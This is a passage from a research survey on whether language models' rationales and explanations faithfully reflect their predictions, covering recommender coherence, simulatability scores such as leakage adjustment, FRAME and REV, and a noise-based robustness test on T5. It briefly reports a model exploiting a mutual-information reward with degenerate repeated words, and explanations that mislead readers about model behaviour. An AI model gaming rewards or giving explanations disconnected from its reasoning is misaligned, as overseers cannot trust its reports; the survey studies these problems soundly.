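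The most direct remedy is to feed the predicted rating into the text generator. Liu and colleagues have a language model assign a probability p(k) to each rating k from 1 to 5. They then average the model's word vectors v(k) for the five numbers:

v = p(1)·v(1) + p(2)·v(2) + … + p(5)·v(5)

The generator receives this average along with the user and the item, so it also has information about the rating's uncertainty. Two human annotators judged 74.0% of the resulting Amazon film explanations coherent, compared with 60.5% when Liu and colleagues hid the rating from the generator. On restaurants and hotels the gains were 4.0 and 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance in samples of 100.

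Shimizu, Wada and colleagues tested the same idea on two existing models in *Disentangling Likes and Dislikes in Personalized Generative Explainable Recommendation* (2024). They classed each explanation as positive, negative or mixed and counted how often it matched the user's actual review. For one model, PETER, feeding in the predicted rating raised the match on Yelp restaurant reviews from 52.4% to 57.4%, and feeding in the true rating raised it to 66.1%. The predicted rating helped less because, when it is wrong, the model writes an explanation that fits the wrong rating. They also added random noise to the true ratings, and the match fell sharply on films and restaurants. Since only the rating changed, this is direct evidence that it influences the text.

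Other systems penalise disagreement during training. Raczyński and colleagues' model, CER, estimates a second rating from the generated text and minimises its distance from the predicted one. SAER, an earlier system that Zhao and colleagues describe, uses a separate sentiment model f for this. For a predicted rating ŝ and a generated text t, the penalty is

(ŝ − f(t))²

Another system, DualPC, trains one model to predict the rating s from the text and another to generate the text from the rating. Both sides of the following equation are ways of writing the joint probability of s and t, so accurate models should satisfy it:

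p(t) · p(s | t) = p(s) · p(t | s)

Zhao and colleagues object that DualPC encourages agreement with the true rating, which may differ from the one the system predicts.

### Measuring coherence

Coherence scores depend heavily on the judge. On Yelp, GPT-4 judged 87.2% of PETER's outputs coherent, while the human annotators in the same study judged 62.0% coherent. Liu and colleagues also used a sentiment model to estimate each text's rating, and counted the text as coherent if the estimate was within one star of the prediction. A three-star prediction therefore matches any estimate from two to four stars.

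Text that is always positive will match most ratings without any link, because most ratings are positive. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by using mutual information, which measures how much the text t reduces uncertainty about the rating s. They divide it by the total uncertainty, the entropy H(s):

[H(s) − H(s | t)] / H(s)

The score is 0 if the text reveals nothing about the rating and 1 if it reveals the rating completely. One system, PEPLER+MF, scored 0.00 on Yelp, yet the sentiment of its text matched the predicted rating 61.27% of the time on a three-way scale. The two outputs can therefore agree about 60% of the time with practically no connection between them.

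Zhao and colleagues also used mutual information as a reward in training. With no other reward, one model scored 1.00 by writing text such as "Food awesome food amazing amazing delicious delicious", because a perfect score requires only that a reader could recover the rating from the text. To get readable sentences, they had to add a penalty for drifting away from the original model and a reward for varied wording. Those sentences still scored 0.94.

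Pan and Wei's *Curr-RLCER* (2026) achieves high agreement between predicted ratings and explanations without explicitly linking them. A language model produces the two in response to separate instructions, and the coherence reward compares the explanation's sentiment with the true rating, not with the model's prediction. Removing this reward lowered a combined score for accuracy and coherence from 0.919 to 0.831 on baby products, so it clearly works as a training signal. But the two outputs could agree because each independently approaches the true rating, especially as the model receives review text as input. The score's coherence term is also lenient. It equals 1 minus a quarter of the gap in stars, so two unrelated ratings drawn evenly from 1 to 5 would score 0.6 on average.

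### Training a model to explain its own predictions

In *Reason2Decide*, Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) applied the label-first design to medical decisions. They trained T5 models on notes from a telephone health service in Alberta, where nurses direct callers to one of 12 levels of care. A comparison system learned labels and rationales as separate tasks. Its label for a gasping infant was to see a doctor within 24 hours, but its rationale called for "immediate evaluation."

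Hasan and colleagues set out to fix a mismatch between training and use. A model trained to explain gold labels isn't trained to explain its own predictions, which may be wrong. They train the model in two stages. In the first, it learns only to write rationales. In the second, it learns to predict a label from the input, and to write a rationale from a prompt that contains the input and a label. The label in the prompt is always the gold one for the first 5% of the second stage. After that, the chance of using the model's own prediction instead rises steadily to 90%.

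Unlike the earlier joint T5 recipe, this training did not reduce label accuracy. On the nurses' notes, T5-Base reached a macro-F1 of 59.92, compared with 57.10 for a model trained only on labels. On a small biomedical dataset, however, the largest model scored 66.58, compared with 66.80 for its label-only counterpart.

It is less clear whether the training strengthens the link. When the prompt contains a wrong prediction, the target text is still the reference rationale, which supports the gold label, so the loss rewards the model for disregarding the predicted label instead of explaining it. A language model judge rated the agreement between rationales and predictions at 4.37 out of 5, against 4.09 for the best comparison system of the same size. But removing the switch to predicted labels left the similarity to reference rationales almost unchanged, and Hasan and colleagues did not report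 the judge's ratings for that version. They also did not have people evaluate the rationales, and none of their measures tests faithfulness.

### When a model ignores its rationale

Of the three designs that write rationales first, only I→R;R→O forces the label to depend on the rationale. If the label predictor can also read the input, it can reach its answer from the input without using the rationale. One of the missed overdoses in Gupta and colleagues' study may be an example. The extractor correctly found a cut straw, a loose pill and what looked like crushed pills, but the predictor still classified the death as not an overdose. Gupta and colleagues think it gave this evidence too little weight relative to the family's denial of drug use, which the extractor had also selected.

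Training for accuracy can encourage a predictor to ignore rationales. The T5 predictor that relied on generated rationales inherited their errors and did worse than a model that used no rationales. A predictor that learned to ignore them would have been more accurate, but its labels would have had no connection to its rationales. Wiegreffe and colleagues suspect that their own predictor ignored rationales once they became gibberish.

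A developer can make a label predictor more likely to rely on the rationale by making it too weak to solve the task from the input alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues mention a system by Latcinnik and Berant that controls the predictor's complexity for this purpose. This doesn't guarantee reliance, so the developer still has to change the rationale and check whether the label changes.

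## Scoring how much a rationale says about the label

A tester who disturbs a model's input and wants to know whether its rationale got worse needs a way to score rationales. Wiegreffe and colleagues scored them by how much they help a reader predict the label, and both of their tests rely on this score. It is a version of simulatability. A simulator, which may be a person or a second model, tries to predict a model's labels twice, once from the inputs alone and once from the inputs and the rationales. Simulatability is the difference in accuracy:

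simulatability = accuracy with the rationale − accuracy without it

If a simulator predicts 70% of the labels from the questions alone and 85% when it also has the rationales, the rationales score the difference, 15 points. Without the subtraction, the score would include labels that were easy to guess from the question.

Researchers used to score rationales mostly by comparing them with human ones, often with BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share. But a good rationale may share few words with the annotator's. BLEU can also favor a rationale that contradicts the model's prediction. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts B when the annotator's label is A. A rationale that defends A will match the annotator's text better than one that defends B.

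In their experiments on e-SNLI, two T5 models wrote rationales with almost the same BLEU scores, 19.54 and 19.41, but got −15.83 and 4.34 on a score based on simulatability. The first model wrote its rationales without the predicted label, and the second wrote them with it.

### The model's label or the gold label

Simulators usually try to predict the model's own label, since that is what the rationale is supposed to explain. Wiegreffe and colleagues used the gold label instead, because under heavy noise their model often produced no recognisable label to predict. Their rationale quality score is

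accuracy of IR→O − accuracy of I→O

For human rationales from CoS-E v1.0, the score is 90.42 − 69.16 = 21.26. Generated rationales did much worse:

| Source of the rationales | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 7.77 | 21.26 | 19.09 |
| Joint model | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |
| Pipeline's generator | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |

A negative score means that the simulator did better without the rationales. This can happen because the rationales are poor or because they clearly support a wrong label. In the second case, a simulator that followed the rationale would predict the model's label but miss the gold label, which would lower the score. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot separate these two causes.

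Their other results suggest that wrong labels alone could account for most of the joint model's negative scores on CoS-E. If the joint model's rationales always revealed its label and the simulator always followed them, the simulator would be right as often as the joint model. The score would then be the joint model's accuracy minus the label-only model's, which is still negative, at −4.32 on CoS-E v1.0 and −6.14 on v1.11. The actual scores are −6.21 and −6.06. This comparison doesn't prove that the simulator followed the rationale on each item.

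The score therefore partly measures the accuracy of the model that wrote the rationales. In the noise test, it will tend to fall along with label accuracy even if the rationales still match the labels. One of the researchers scored 60 items from e-SNLI and CoS-E v1.11 by hand and agreed with the automatic score on 82.5% of them. That supports using a model as the simulator, but it doesn't remove this confound.

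### Label leakage

Using the model's own label as the target removes the penalty for wrong predictions, but a rationale can still make the label easy to predict by simply repeating it. Hase and colleagues call this label leakage, and count a rationale as leaking if the simulator can predict the model's label from the rationale alone. By this measure, about 85% of the human rationales in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault, since a good reason often makes its conclusion obvious, but they want to know what the rest of the rationale contributes.

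Their simulator is a copy of T5-Base trained to predict the model's labels. During training they randomly leave out either the input or the rationale, so that it learns to use each one. They then divide the test items into leaking and non-leaking groups, calculate the average gain from the rationale in each group, and take the mean of the two averages:

adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

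Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak the label and raise accuracy by 0.30 on average, while the other 20 lower it by 0.05. The unadjusted gain is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.23. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (0.30 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.125. It is lower because each non-leaking rationale now counts four times as much as a leaking one, and the non-leaking rationales had the worse results.

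Hase and colleagues compared human rationales with those from four T5 designs. The scores below are in percentage points.

| Source of the rationales | Simulator accuracy, CoS-E v1.0 | Adjusted score, CoS-E v1.0 | Adjusted score, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 90.11 | 14.73 | 4.31 |
| Joint training, rationale written with the label | 92.31 | −1.31 | 4.34 |
| Joint training, rationale written without the label | 81.05 | −7.07 | −15.83 |
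| Pipeline, rationale written without a label | 82.21 | 3.76 | 0.55 |
| Pipeline, one rationale for every label | 88.53 | 10.32 | 6.74 |

On CoS-E, the simulator was most accurate with rationales from the joint design that receives the label, which is the design most like the T5 joint model. It reached 92.31% accuracy, higher than with human rationales. But the adjusted score for these rationales was −1.31, which is indistinguishable from zero, while human rationales scored 14.73. The high accuracy evidently came from leakage and from labels that were easy to guess without a rationale.

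The adjustment makes the score less precise when nearly all rationales leak. If 97% do, the other 3% determine half the score, and each of them has about 32 times the weight of a leaking one. On e-SNLI, both designs that write the rationale with a label have confidence intervals of more than four points either way, despite a test set of almost 10,000 pairs. The adjustment also doesn't remove the effect of leakage within the leaking group, where a rationale that only states the label still gets full credit. It only limits how much that group contributes to the score.

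Three of the researchers checked the automatic simulator by doing its task themselves on 600 items. Their judgements of which rationales leaked the label correlated at 0.53 with the simulator's, but their item-level gains correlated at only 0.29. They also collected 902 quality ratings from crowdworkers, which had little relation to the item-level gains. The ratings were most closely associated with leakage, so people tended to prefer rationales that revealed the label. This is another reason not to use ratings to measure faithfulness.

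### FRAME: testing the scores

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, proposed three axioms that any score of this kind should satisfy:

1. The best possible rationale should get the highest score. They take this to be the model's predicted label, on its own, because nothing can be more consistent with a label than the label itself.
2. Rewording that rationale without changing its meaning should leave the score about the same, and changing its meaning should change the score.
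3. The score for the bare label should not depend on how accurate the model is.

Chan and colleagues tested several scores on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E, and none of the existing ones satisfied all three axioms. They attribute this to the simulator's pretraining. A simulator such as T5 has learned enough from other text that it can often predict the label without the rationale, so the score mixes the rationale's contribution with the simulator's prior knowledge.

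They fix this by starting the simulator from random weights and training it only on the task, with the model's predicted labels as targets. The table gives results for e-SNLI in percentage points. The "gap" is the difference in the bare label's score between items the model got right and items it got wrong.

| Simulator | Score of the bare label | Change when its meaning changes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
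| Pretrained, trained on gold labels | −1.70 | 40.53 | 20.18 |
| Pretrained, trained on predicted labels | 9.10 | 5.23 | 32.97 |
| Not pretrained, trained on predicted labels | 54.77 | 40.83 | 1.85 |

The top row corresponds to the simulator in the T5 study, and the middle row resembles the one by Hase and colleagues. The gap of 32.97 points arises because a capable simulator usually predicts the model's label from the sentence pair when the model is right, so stating the label adds little. When the model is wrong, the simulator usually guesses something else, so stating the label adds a lot.

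The repair worked well on axioms 1 and 3 but less consistently on axiom 2. On CoS-E v1.0, changing the meaning of the bare label moved the repaired score by 26.21 points, compared with 83.09 for the pretrained simulator trained on gold labels. Part of the improvement on axiom 1 arises because a simulator that guesses badly from the input has more room to gain from a rationale. Removing pretraining probably also makes the simulator worse at interpreting rationales. Using a fact about how mushrooms spoil, for example, takes more knowledge than matching the word "refrigerator" in a rationale to an answer choice.

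A small study with people illustrates the same trade-off. Chan and colleagues replaced every letter in 50 CoS-E items with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp" and five annotators couldn't use their knowledge of language. The annotators had to learn the task from patterns in the scrambled text, which made it easy to benefit from a repeated label but almost impossible to benefit from an argument. The bare label's score rose from 51.6 points with ordinary text to 71.6 with scrambled text, although the score with ordinary text varied widely between annotators.

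Chan and colleagues recognise that the bare label gets the highest score even though it reveals very little about anyone's reasoning. They also point out that the score is informative about faithfulness only if the simulator reasons much as the original model does. Yet the simulator has to be a different model, because a model that simulated itself would predict its own labels perfectly without any rationale. They conclude that future evaluations should go beyond these scores.

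### REV: what the rationale adds

In FRAME, the ideal rationale is the bare label, while Hase and colleagues try to control for the label's effect. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) goes further and gives no credit for restating the label. It compares each rationale with a vacuous one, a sentence that only combines the question and the label. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the label "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

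They fine-tune two copies of T5-Large to predict the label y. One, g, reads the rationale r together with the vacuous sentence b, and the other, g′, reads only the vacuous sentence. The score is

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

If g′ gives the label a probability of 0.6 and g gives it 0.9, the score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive score means the rationale adds information in support of the label, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it does not support the label. The hamburger rationale, which mostly restates its label, should score close to zero. A rationale for a wrong label can still score well if it adds new information supporting that label, so REV doesn't have the confound in the T5 study's score.

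In a test on common-sense questions, all three scores (REV, the leakage-adjusted score and the T5 study's score) ranked human rationales highest. But the two older scores also rated the vacuous sentences highly, while REV rated them low. REV also gave lower scores to knowledge-base sentences that contained the right answer but didn't explain it.

One problem with REV is that the vacuous sentence already contains the label. A log probability cannot exceed zero, so REV can never exceed −log g′(y | b). A rationale can therefore score above zero only if g′ gives the label a probability below 1 even though the vacuous sentence contains it, and a better evaluator could lower the scores of good rationales. REV also measures only what is in the text, so a rationale that gives relevant facts will score well even if those facts played no part in the model's prediction.

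A rationale that only states the label can reasonably get the maximum score on a test of whether the rationale depends on the label, because no other text depends on it as completely, and the minimum score on a test of whether the rationale gives a reason. Reporting both scores would identify rationales like the hamburger one.

### Predicting behaviour on changed inputs

Leakage is less of a problem when the simulator has to predict the model's answer to a different question. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. An explanation that only repeated the answer "yes" would give the reader no reason to expect this. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea, called counterfactual simulatability, to free-text explanations.

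GPT-4, for example, said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but answered no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. On yes/no questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the answer that people inferred from their explanations about 80% of the time. This precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations, with a correlation of about 0.02. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when a model had to defend the answer it had rejected, so the measure did detect deliberately bad explanations.

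These precision figures don't subtract what people could have predicted without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does make this comparison, for 18 newer models that include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model explains its answer to a question such as whether a patient has heart disease, and five other models predict what it will say about a similar case. The study uses 7,000 pairs of real cases from seven datasets, and in most of them the two cases differ in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain. To allow for how much room there is to improve, it divides the gain by the largest possible gain:

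normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An increase from 70% to 80% gives a score of 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. Averaged over models, the score was 42.8% on diabetes cases but 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. A model that answers inconsistently cannot reach 100%, but this accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, the highest achievable score was 77.8%, and the actual score was 35.6%.

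Some explanations misled every predictor, on about 6% to 15% of the pairs depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve.

An explanation could improve predictions just by describing the task well, even if it had no connection to the model that wrote it. The study tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. Normalised gains for the five families were 28.0% to 33.2% with these substitutes, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations gave larger gains in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence that they contain some information specific to the model. But substitutes provided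 88% to 95% of the gain. Models that give the same answer may also reason alike, in which case a substitute could be accurate too. The difference from a substitute is therefore a better measure of the link between an answer and its explanation than the overall gain, which is a poor one.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. It tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage, and used GPT-5-mini as the simulator. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the simulator's exact-match accuracy by 18 to 24 points, whereas reasons written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model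 would decline to say when that office was founded. This fact about the passage would help predict any careful reader's answer. Llama-3's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama-3's answers and by 18.2 points on average when predicting the other two models' answers.

Most of these gains come from models acting as simulators, and people may benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. Each of the 50 original questions had seven changed versions, with changes such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, adding background facts, or altering a quantifier ("all" to "some"). Participants first saw GPT-4's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to a changed version, then did the same with GPT-4's explanation as well.

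Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of 14 answers in 700, which may well be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question. Some led participants to change correct predictions to wrong ones. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous, and predicted its answer incorrectly.

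In the same study, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. These models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. On questions that people also answered, the model's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so a large gain for an automatic simulator is weak evidence that a rationale will help a person predict the model.

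## Testing whether noise breaks the label and the rationale together

A tester who can score rationales can measure how quickly they get worse as noise disturbs the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared this decline with the noise's effect on the label, in a test they call robustness equivalence. They reason that if the same internal computation produces both outputs, both should break at about the same noise level.

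### The procedure

T5 converts each input token into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in T5-Base), before it does anything else with the text. The test adds random noise to these numbers:

1. Choose a noise level, σ².
2. For every input token i, draw a random vector ε(i) whose entries have mean zero and variance σ², and add it to the embedding: x̃(i) = x(i) + ε(i).
3. Let the joint model generate a label and a rationale from the noisy embeddings. Its weights stay as training left them.
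4. Count how many labels differ from the ones the model gave without noise, and compute its accuracy.
5. Score the rationales with the rationale quality score, which is a simulator's gain in accuracy on the gold label.
6. Repeat with other values of σ² and plot one curve for the labels and one for the rationales.
7. Compare the noise levels at which the two curves fall most steeply.

At any noise level there are four possible outcomes:

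| | Rationale stable | Rationale unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Label stable | Pass | Fail |
| Label unstable | Fail | Pass |

If noise changes the label but not the rationale, the same rationale accompanies two different labels, so it cannot explain why the label changed. If noise makes the rationale incoherent but leaves the label unchanged, the information behind the label was still available, but the rationale did not reflect it. In both cases, the label and the rationale seem to depend on different things.

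A label that outlasts its rationale under noise is weaker evidence against a link between them than the reverse, because a rationale has more tokens that noise can change. If each token independently has a 97% chance of staying intact, a one-token label survives 97% of the time, but all 13 tokens of an average CoS-E v1.0 rationale survive only 67% of the time (0.97¹³). Some gap between the label and rationale curves is therefore compatible with a strong link.

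If the label and the rationale both stay stable under noise, this is little evidence that they are tied together, since any model passes if the noise is weak enough. The test is informative at noise levels that change some outputs but not others.

### What happened to T5

On CoS-E v1.0, the joint model's accuracy dropped most between σ² = 15 and σ² = 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. Most label changes came between 10 and 20 on CoS-E v1.11 and between 15 and 30 on e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that the model's labels and rationales were closely associated on all three datasets.

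Their sample outputs show how the noise affects individual questions. One is about where a man would have air conditioning installed so that he can watch a game, and the correct answer is "house".

| σ² | Label | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5 and 10 | house | "a house is the only place that would have air conditioning" |
| 15 | house | The same, with "will" in place of "would" |
| 20 | movie theatre | "movie theatre is the only option that is not a movie. 911 911 911" |
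| 25 | None | "explain" over and over, then "movie theatre" |
| 30 | None | "house of house of house of" and so on |
| 35 | None | "house of house of office office office" and so on |

The label and the rationale both stay stable up to σ² = 15 and change at 20, as the test requires. But the rationale at 20 is the same template with the new label inserted. The explicit link from label to rationale is enough to produce this joint change, so the change isn't evidence that the rationale comes from the same computation that chose the label.

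Another question is what using a computer to talk to a granddaughter might cause. The correct answer is "happiness", but T5 answered "stress" at every noise level up to 15. Its rationale changed at level 10, from "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter" to "a computer is used to talk to people". Whether this counts as a stable rationale depends on how much change the tester allows. Neither version mentions stress, so a simulator would probably score them about the same.

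### Why accuracy falls to zero and rationale quality recovers

Under heavy noise, T5's accuracy fell to zero, below the roughly one-third expected from guessing among three answer choices. At these noise levels, T5 leaves out the delimiter between label and rationale (the word "explanation" and a colon), and its output often mentions several answer choices. Wiegreffe and colleagues could not tell which was the label, so they marked all such outputs wrong.

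Part of the drop in accuracy is therefore a loss of formatting. When asked what to do when communicating with a boss, T5 correctly answered "transfer of information" up to σ² = 15. At 20, its output still began with those words but lacked the delimiter, so the answer is wrong under this rule. Without the delimiter, it is also unclear where the rationale starts. A single formatting error can damage both the label and the rationale and bring the two curves closer together. The noise may cause this error directly, because it also affects the word "explain", which instructs T5 to write a rationale.

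Rationale quality, by contrast, falls to a minimum and then rises again, even though the text keeps getting worse. Wiegreffe and colleagues suspect that their simulator stops using rationales once they turn into gibberish and answers from the question alone, so its accuracy returns towards what it would be without a rationale. A fluent rationale for a wrong answer, such as the sentence about the movie theatre, does more harm than "house of house of house of" because it points the simulator to the wrong choice.

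The lowest point of the curve is therefore the noise level at which the rationales mislead the simulator most, not necessarily the level at which they become gibberish. If gibberish had no effect on the simulator, it would score 0, which is higher than the score of T5's undisturbed rationales on CoS-E v1.0.

### A different score can reverse the result

Chen and colleagues, who devised the REV score, repeated the noise procedure on T5-Large using ECQA, a dataset of common-sense questions whose human rationales are better than those in CoS-E. They wanted to find out how sensitive the scores were, but their results are also relevant to the test itself.

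For a model that writes its label first, REV held steady until the noise reached about σ² = 20, even though the noise was already causing wrong labels. The model made up reasonable-sounding rationales for those labels, and REV can score such rationales highly. The rationale quality score changed quite differently because items with wrong predictions came to dominate it.

In one item, the question is what is likely to happen to someone who does housework all day. The model answered "get tired" up to a noise level of σ² = 10, "backache" at 15, "boredom" at 20 and "backache" again at 25. Each time the answer changed, the model wrote a rationale about the new one. REV was 1.36 without noise and 1.33 at 25, and fell to 0 only at 30, where the output no longer contained a recognisable answer.

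According to REV, this item has an unstable label and a stable rationale at σ² = 25, which counts as a failure, even though the rationale changed whenever the label did. This happens because the four outcomes depend on whether the rationale changes, while REV and the rationale quality score measure how good it is. If a model produces equally good rationales for all its answers, their quality will stay constant even as their content changes. Comparing the meaning of each noisy rationale with that of the original would fit the test better than either score.

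Chen and colleagues also tested a model that writes its rationale first, and in one example the rationale stops supporting the label as noise increases. The question is what happens to people who don't pay attention when bathing. Up to σ² = 10, the rationale says that they may slip and fall, and the model gives that answer. At σ² = 15, the answer is the same, but the rationale says only that bathing is "a process of washing the body" and that not paying attention means not paying enough attention. The label evidently no longer depended on a stated reason about slipping, yet REV fell only from 1.28 to 1.20.

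At σ² = 30, this model's rationale ended in fragments of words, but its label was again "slip and fall", which could easily be luck. For the rationale-first model, Chen and colleagues took the most probable of the five answer choices as the label, so even a badly disturbed model always gave a valid one. This avoids the missing-delimiter problem, but they note that it weakens the consistency between label and rationale.

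### Breaking together without a link

T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that generates the output. The noise enters before the encoder, so everything the model does afterwards depends on damaged input. The same would be true of a model with two decoders, one for labels and one for rationales, that shared an encoder but had no other connection. With enough noise, the encoder could no longer represent the question, and both decoders would fail. They would probably fail at similar noise levels, since they need much the same words from the question. Their curves would then look like those of a model whose labels and rationales are closely linked.

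The published curves are also averages over all items, and averages cannot show whether the same items broke. Suppose that at some noise level 70 of 100 labels and 70 of 100 rationales stay stable. Two very different sets of results fit these totals:

| | Both stable | Only label stable | Only rationale stable | Neither stable | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 0.52 |
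| Model B | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 58% | 0 |

Cohen's kappa, in the last column, corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Both models have stable labels on 70% of items and stable rationales on 70%, so a plot of averages doesn't distinguish them. If the label and rationale are independent, both are stable on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items and both unstable on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the expected agreement is 58%. Model A's agreement is 80%, which is 22 points higher out of a possible 42 and gives a kappa of 0.52. Model B's agreement is exactly 58%, so knowing that its label is unstable doesn't help predict whether its rationale is.

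Other splits with the same totals give kappas that are even further apart. Kappa would be 1 if the same 30 items lost both outputs, and −0.43 if 30 items lost only the label and another 30 lost only the rationale. The two curves could coincide perfectly in all of these cases.

A kappa above zero doesn't show that the label and the rationale are linked either. The two unconnected networks described earlier matched on 70% of items because hard items disrupted both, and their kappa is 0.38.

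### Loose thresholds

Parcalabescu and Frank were surprised that T5 passed. They suggest the result may mean little because the thresholds for calling the two outputs similar were loosely defined, and because Wiegreffe and colleagues neither justified their hyperparameters and design choices well nor tested the effect of varying them.

The first complaint is easy to confirm, because Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the regions where the curves fall most steeply but didn't say how far apart those regions could be before a model failed the test. In an earlier version of the analysis, they scored rationales by how well a model could predict the gold label from the rationale alone. On CoS-E v1.0, this measure fell between σ² = 5 and σ² = 20, while the label measures fell between 10 and 20. They described this as slightly different behaviour and still concluded that the association was high.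 Without a limit set in advance, it is hard to know what result would have changed their conclusion.

A tester could set such a limit by finding the noise level at which half the labels have changed and the level at which half the rationales have changed in meaning. The difference between the two levels, with a confidence interval, would give a result that could fail the check. The sample outputs are at steps of 5 in σ², which is too coarse for this because a label that changed at 16 and a rationale that changed at 19 would both appear to change at 20.

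Several untested choices could affect the outcome:

- The noise covers the instruction and the answer choices as well as the question. Noise on the question alone might preserve the format and leave more outputs to compare.
- It has the same variance for every token, so an article receives as much as the word that decides the answer.
- The results come from one size of T5, and a given σ² may be mild for a model with large embedding values and severe for a model with small ones.

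The last problem also affects tests that edit text. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, argue that researchers cannot interpret an unchanged answer without knowing whether the edit should have changed it. For example, calling bacon a vegetable instead of a meat changes the meaning greatly but may be irrelevant to the question. They graded edits from 0 to 3 by how much each one shifted support from one answer to another. In existing datasets of altered reasoning steps, more than half the edits scored 0 or 1.

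Le and colleagues also tried to measure the strength of the edits automatically. The distance between embeddings of the original and edited texts had almost no correlation with a human annotator's grades (−0.06 for edited reasoning and −0.10 for edited questions). Grades from a language model given the question, the reasoning and the grading criteria had a correlation of 0.89 with the annotator's in both cases. So the size of a change, as measured by embedding distance, is a poor guide to whether it matters for the answer.

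The noise level σ² likewise measures only the size of the change. People can't grade a noisy embedding the way Le and colleagues graded edits, because it doesn't correspond to a readable sentence. A tester can, however, compare models at noise levels that change the same share of each model's labels, such as 30%, rather than at the same σ².

### Three improvements

The most basic improvement is to record whether noise changes the label and whether it changes the rationale for every item, then report how often the two outcomes agree, using kappa to correct for chance. Because the noise is random, a tester can also hold difficulty constant by drawing noise many times for the same question and checking whether the draws that flip the label are the same ones that change the rationale. This works best at noise levels that change a fair share of outputs, since kappa becomes unreliable when nearly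 all outputs change or nearly none do.

Neither the T5 study nor Chen and colleagues' repetition of it reports item-level agreement. Both give averages and a few sample outputs, although Chen and colleagues also plotted their scores separately for right and wrong predictions. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) ran an item-level analysis on 75 language models, but with inserted words instead of noise. They computed the correlation, across items, between whether the label changed and whether the rationale mentioned the inserted word. They warn that this correlation depends heavily on how often the edits change the label. Kappa has a similar problem at extreme noise levels.

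Item-level agreement still cannot distinguish a link between the label and the rationale from the effects of noise on their shared input. A tester also needs a comparison with models that have no such link, such as one trained only to predict labels and another trained only to write rationales, both given the same noisy inputs. If their outputs agreed on 76% of items and the joint model's on 80%, damage to the input could account for most of the agreement, and only the four-point difference would suggest a link.

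Those four points could still come from the joint model reading its own label. To check this, a third system can use one model to predict the label and a separate one to write a rationale from the input and that label. This system has the explicit link but no shared internal computation. If it also reached 80%, the joint model's score would not be evidence of an implicit link, which the test is meant to detect.

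Wiegreffe and colleagues had already trained the two models for the simpler comparison, I→O and I→R, on all three datasets, but they report noise results only for the joint model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a thesis on models that answer questions about images, makes similar comparisons for other metrics. It starts from a model with one part that predicts the answer and another that writes the rationale, and includes versions in which the second part receives only the question and the predicted answer. According to the thesis, these versions should score worse because the second part gets no information about how the model reached its answer. The thesis also describes robustness equivalence but doesn't use it as one of its metrics.

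The third improvement, which Wiegreffe and colleagues suggested as future work, is to edit words instead of adding noise to embeddings. Because the edited input is still a question, the model is less likely to stop following the output format, and a tester can judge whether the edit ought to matter. Testers can also edit the input to commercial models, whose embeddings they usually can't access.

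*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) tested four model set-ups by inserting words into their inputs. Some set-ups used a single multi-task model and others used separate models. All four had similar results, with no consistent ranking. This suggests that training one model on both tasks does not by itself make rationales respond better to whatever changed the label. This result doesn't replace the comparison with unconnected models, because two separate models are still linked if one reads the other's output.

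## Testing whether the label and the rationale depend on the same words

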